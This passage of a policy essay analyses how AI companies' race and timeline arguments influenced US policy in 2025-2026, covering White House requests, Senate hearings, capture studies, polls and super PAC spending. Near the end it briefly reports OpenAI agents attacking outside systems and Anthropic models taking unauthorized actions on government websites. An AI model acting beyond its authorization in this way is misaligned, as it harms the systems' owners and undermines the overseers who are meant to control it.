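Much of this resembles what Anthropic requested in June, without the binding parts. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It includes no waiting period and gives officials no power to stop a release. Its standards will come from meetings of the companies they apply to, the arrangement that critics of regulatory capture should fear most. Sacks nevertheless praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

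The accord leaves open the possibility of writing its measures into law. If Congress did so, the companies would at least have to do what they have already promised. That would make outside audits much more useful, because developers couldn't cancel them when the findings were bad.

State legislatures have been more willing to act, within limits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared their frontier AI bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice had become law. Stigler would have predicted this pattern, but it could also have a more innocent cause, since legislators who don't know how to test an AI model will naturally start with what developers already do. Either way, the companies have mostly faced rules that require little change from them, and the laws that would slow them down,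 including the ones they now ask for, have not passed.

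## Whether these arguments move policy: documents, hearings, money and votes

In 2025, AI companies got much of what they wanted from the White House and very little from Congress. The table compares ten of their main requests from that year with what the government had done by early December 2026. A request counts as refused if it has made no progress, even if no official formally turned it down.

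| Request | Who asked | Who had to act | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster federal permits for data centers and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | President and agencies | Executive order of July 2025 | Granted |
| More federal use of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | President and agencies | Easier procurement, and defense contracts worth up to $200 million each | Granted |
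| Lighter limits on American cloud companies' use of chips abroad | Google | Commerce Department | Dropped a Biden-era export rule in May 2025 | Granted |
| A national target of 50 GW for AI | Anthropic | President | No target in the Action Plan | Refused |
| Tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic | Commerce Department | Allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and later its H200 | Refused |
| Faster grid connections | OpenAI | FERC and grid operators | Orders in June 2026, with the operators' new rules awaiting approval | Partly granted |
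| A federal testing body, established in law | Anthropic | Commerce Department, then Congress | Kept under a new name, CAISI, but without a law | Partly granted |
| An override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Congress | No statute, only an executive order against state laws | Refused |
| Tax credits and loans for data centers | OpenAI | Congress | No extension of the chip-factory credit to data centers | Refused |
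| Compulsory safety disclosure by frontier developers | Anthropic | Congress | No federal law | Refused |

When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission. Anthropic praised the measures on permits, procurement and testing, but wanted the plan to do more on public reporting about safety. It also objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China.

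### Who had to act

Perhaps requests succeed when the president can act alone and stall when Congress or the states have to agree. The table supports about half of this explanation. None of the three requests that depended on Congress succeeded, but the executive branch also refused two of the five that it could have granted by itself. (Ten requests is a small sample, and another author might choose or mark them differently.)

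The race argument supports chip controls better than it supports faster permits, because China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. Yet the Trump administration sped up permits and loosened chip controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that several of Trump's officials did not believe AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". These officials wanted the world to run on American technology. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with David Sacks's argument that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

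So Anthropic, the company with the most specific short timeline, lost on the request that depended most on that timeline. The successful requests were ones officials could support without expecting AGI soon.

Congress sometimes helps the industry. The Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, but the bill still raised the tax credit for chip factories. Few legislators objected to more chip factories, while the moratorium divided Republicans and would have taken power from every state. Most states have also helped the industry by offering tax breaks for data centers, which they expected to benefit from.

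A president can also withdraw support he grants on his own authority. Anthropic won one of the defense contracts in mid-2025, and the government later put the company on a national security blacklist.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Officials may grant requests for policies they already favored. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House did not ask companies for their ideas until February.

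Unexpected successes are much better evidence of influence than expected ones. Suppose the White House had a 90% chance of speeding up permits without the companies' letters and a 95% chance with them. If it did speed them up, the chance that the letters made the difference would be only about 5% (5 ÷ 95). If the letters instead raised the chance from 5% to 30%, that figure would be about 83% (25 ÷ 30). None of the three granted requests in the table was a surprise from this administration.

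*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching a group's preferences does not by itself show that the group has captured the regulator. The paper also reviews research on how agencies use public comments. One study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

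Tran and colleagues' own data cover 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what one theory of capture predicts, which is that companies will swamp regulators with technical evidence. However, the study counted citations, which is weak evidence of whose comments officials believed, and companies can also make their case in private meetings.

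The industry may also influence policy before it makes any written submission. Transformer points out that Krishnan came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the science adviser Michael Kratsios from the AI company Scale AI. Altman and several large technology companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. If the industry's views reached the White House through these appointments, the March submissions would match policy without having caused it.

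The companies may also have written what they thought officials wanted to hear. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and brought it into every proposal. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The refusals in the table suggest she was exaggerating.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI in 2017, warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that OpenAI had to match. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

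The best evidence that these arguments influenced policy comes from the Biden administration. After ChatGPT appeared, some senior officials took seriously the idea that AGI was close and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. They made slowing China's access to chips a central policy. Transformer traces this partly to people who had worked on advanced AI at research groups before joining the government. Timelines seem to have mattered because officials believed them, and the policy weakened when officials who didn't believe them took over. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of those research groups.

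### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Hearings are a more direct record of what companies told legislators. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which doesn't match the paper's total of 21.

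Leach sorted passages of up to six lines by theme and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated. The three that stood out were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh security concerns and the abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthened democracy.

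These examples show that witnesses and senators talked in similar ways, but not who persuaded whom. Coons could easily have held his view of China for years. Leach coded the passages alone and quotes typical ones without counting how often each idea appeared, so readers can't tell whether AI nationalism dominated the hearings or just came up in them. The paper also assumes that AI will never live up to the industry's promises, an assumption that the mathematical results of 2026 make hard to defend.

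In September 2023, the subcommittee's leaders, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, and Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, proposed licensing for advanced AI, so the hearings had not persuaded them to favor light rules, either. Blumenthal had said that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he doubted that anyone would pause its development because companies were in a "gold rush".

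### What policy experts said about capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked at influence that leaves less of a public record. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They defined capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count.

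| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting means shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. One example from the interviews was the claim that the United States must avoid regulating AI in order to win an arms race with China.

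Most of the experts feared that companies would get rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking. One expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured.

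The interviews record what informed outsiders believed, since Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. The study is out of date on money, because the interviews took place about eighteen months before the industry's largest political fund appeared. Interviewees called donations and gifts important in only four interviews. Wei and colleagues also cite an estimate that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

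Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms and find that "national interest" is one of the three most common justifications. It is harder to establish whether each instance harmed the public than whether a company used the argument.

### Do race and timeline messages change minds?

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the views people already held. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no date. The dates hardly changed support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly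 increased people's worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed the most believable.

The experiment was about jobs, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a warning about cyberattacks or loss of control. It suggests that an earlier date is not necessarily more persuasive. Readers may also find a near date easier to believe now than in early 2024.

An experiment published in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested messages about the AI race with China. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, which did little to change their preferences. Others read a warning, attributed to Elon Musk, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. This reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%. But a similar warning attributed to Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to common humanity,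 had little effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or the wording.

Legislators are a more relevant audience than the public. Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, stressing technological competition in some messages and ethics in others. Measured by clicks on links and webinar sign-ups, the two themes attracted about equal interest in both parties, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). These measures don't show how legislators would vote, but the result gives companies little reason to think that talk of competition is especially effective with them.

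Polls show that many Americans accept the premise of an AI race and still want regulation. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. Respondents were three times as likely to think China was ahead as to think the United States was, although American models lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly fits the White House's description of a race.

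When pollsters make voters choose, however, most put safety first. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports a similar result from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. Respondents give up nothing by choosing safety in a poll, and their answers can't show how voters would react to an actual Chinese lead.

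The preference for rules extends beyond the United States. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Campaign money

The companies and their investors also tried to influence who was elected. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). According to Transformer, it raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PAC's practical aim was to block state AI rules and punish legislators who pushed for them. Meta set up two other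 super PACs, one of them for California.

A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of the network's groups in February 2026, so companies paid for both sides of the argument.

Industry advertising had used China as an argument before. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about protecting the country's "competitive edge".

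The largest fight of the primaries was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against him, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). At least one ad attacked him because Palantir, his former employer, worked for the immigration agency ICE, a subject more likely to sway Democratic voters than competition with China.

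Bores lost in June, which may have frightened other legislators. But his law still takes effect in January, and Illinois passed a stricter one in July. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The industry then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

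Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed in November lost, and so did the groups' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which is on the opposing side, called it a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI money together. The side this money backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was probably crypto money, because even if Leading the Future had spent all its remaining cash on those races in the last week, it would have accounted for only about 40% of the total.

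The losses don't prove that voters rejected the super PACs' views on AI. Democrats won both chambers, so any group that backed Republicans in close races would have done badly. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats in important races, but complaints about higher bills and noise are different from complaints that frontier models are regulated too little.

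Victories are just as hard to interpret. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PACs went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. The money can't have changed who won those races, though it may still make a new member of Congress more willing to take a meeting.

### After the September appeals

On 12 September 2026, Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, which the White House had not already wanted. Their appeal is therefore a better test of influence than the requests for permits. Three days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. More than eleven weeks after the appeal, Congress had passed no new law.

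Eleven weeks is a short time for Congress, especially with an election in the middle, so the delay doesn't show that members dismissed the warnings. The White House reached its accord with the companies in 17 days. As in 2025, the executive branch moved quickly and granted the part of the companies' request that it found easiest to accept, in this case voluntary commitments.

The administration's move toward testing is still notable because Trump began his term by rolling back safety rules. The voluntary reviews in June and the accord in September are the best evidence that something changed officials' minds, though it may not have been the forecasts. By September, models had shown serious hacking abilities, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. Officials could respond to those events without accepting anyone's timeline.

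Some officials were tiring of the people making the warnings. Ten days before the election, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported complaints from both parties that executives promised prosperity while also predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

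The administration's more specific grievance was that Amodei had attended the gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had taken unauthorized actions on government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published its account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. The company replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

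Anthropic then circulated a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had generally opposed. The bill defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths, a threshold similar to those California and other states had already used. Anthropic's head of public affairs later withdrew parts of the bill. OpenAI also had critics, including Bores, who called its proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

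Several of these politicians were campaigning for their parties, and some of Curi's other sources were anonymous. The politicians also drew different conclusions from their irritation. Moreno wanted Amodei to stop alarming people. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that billionaires could not be trusted "to make decisions to keep us safe", which is an argument for having someone other than the companies write the rules.
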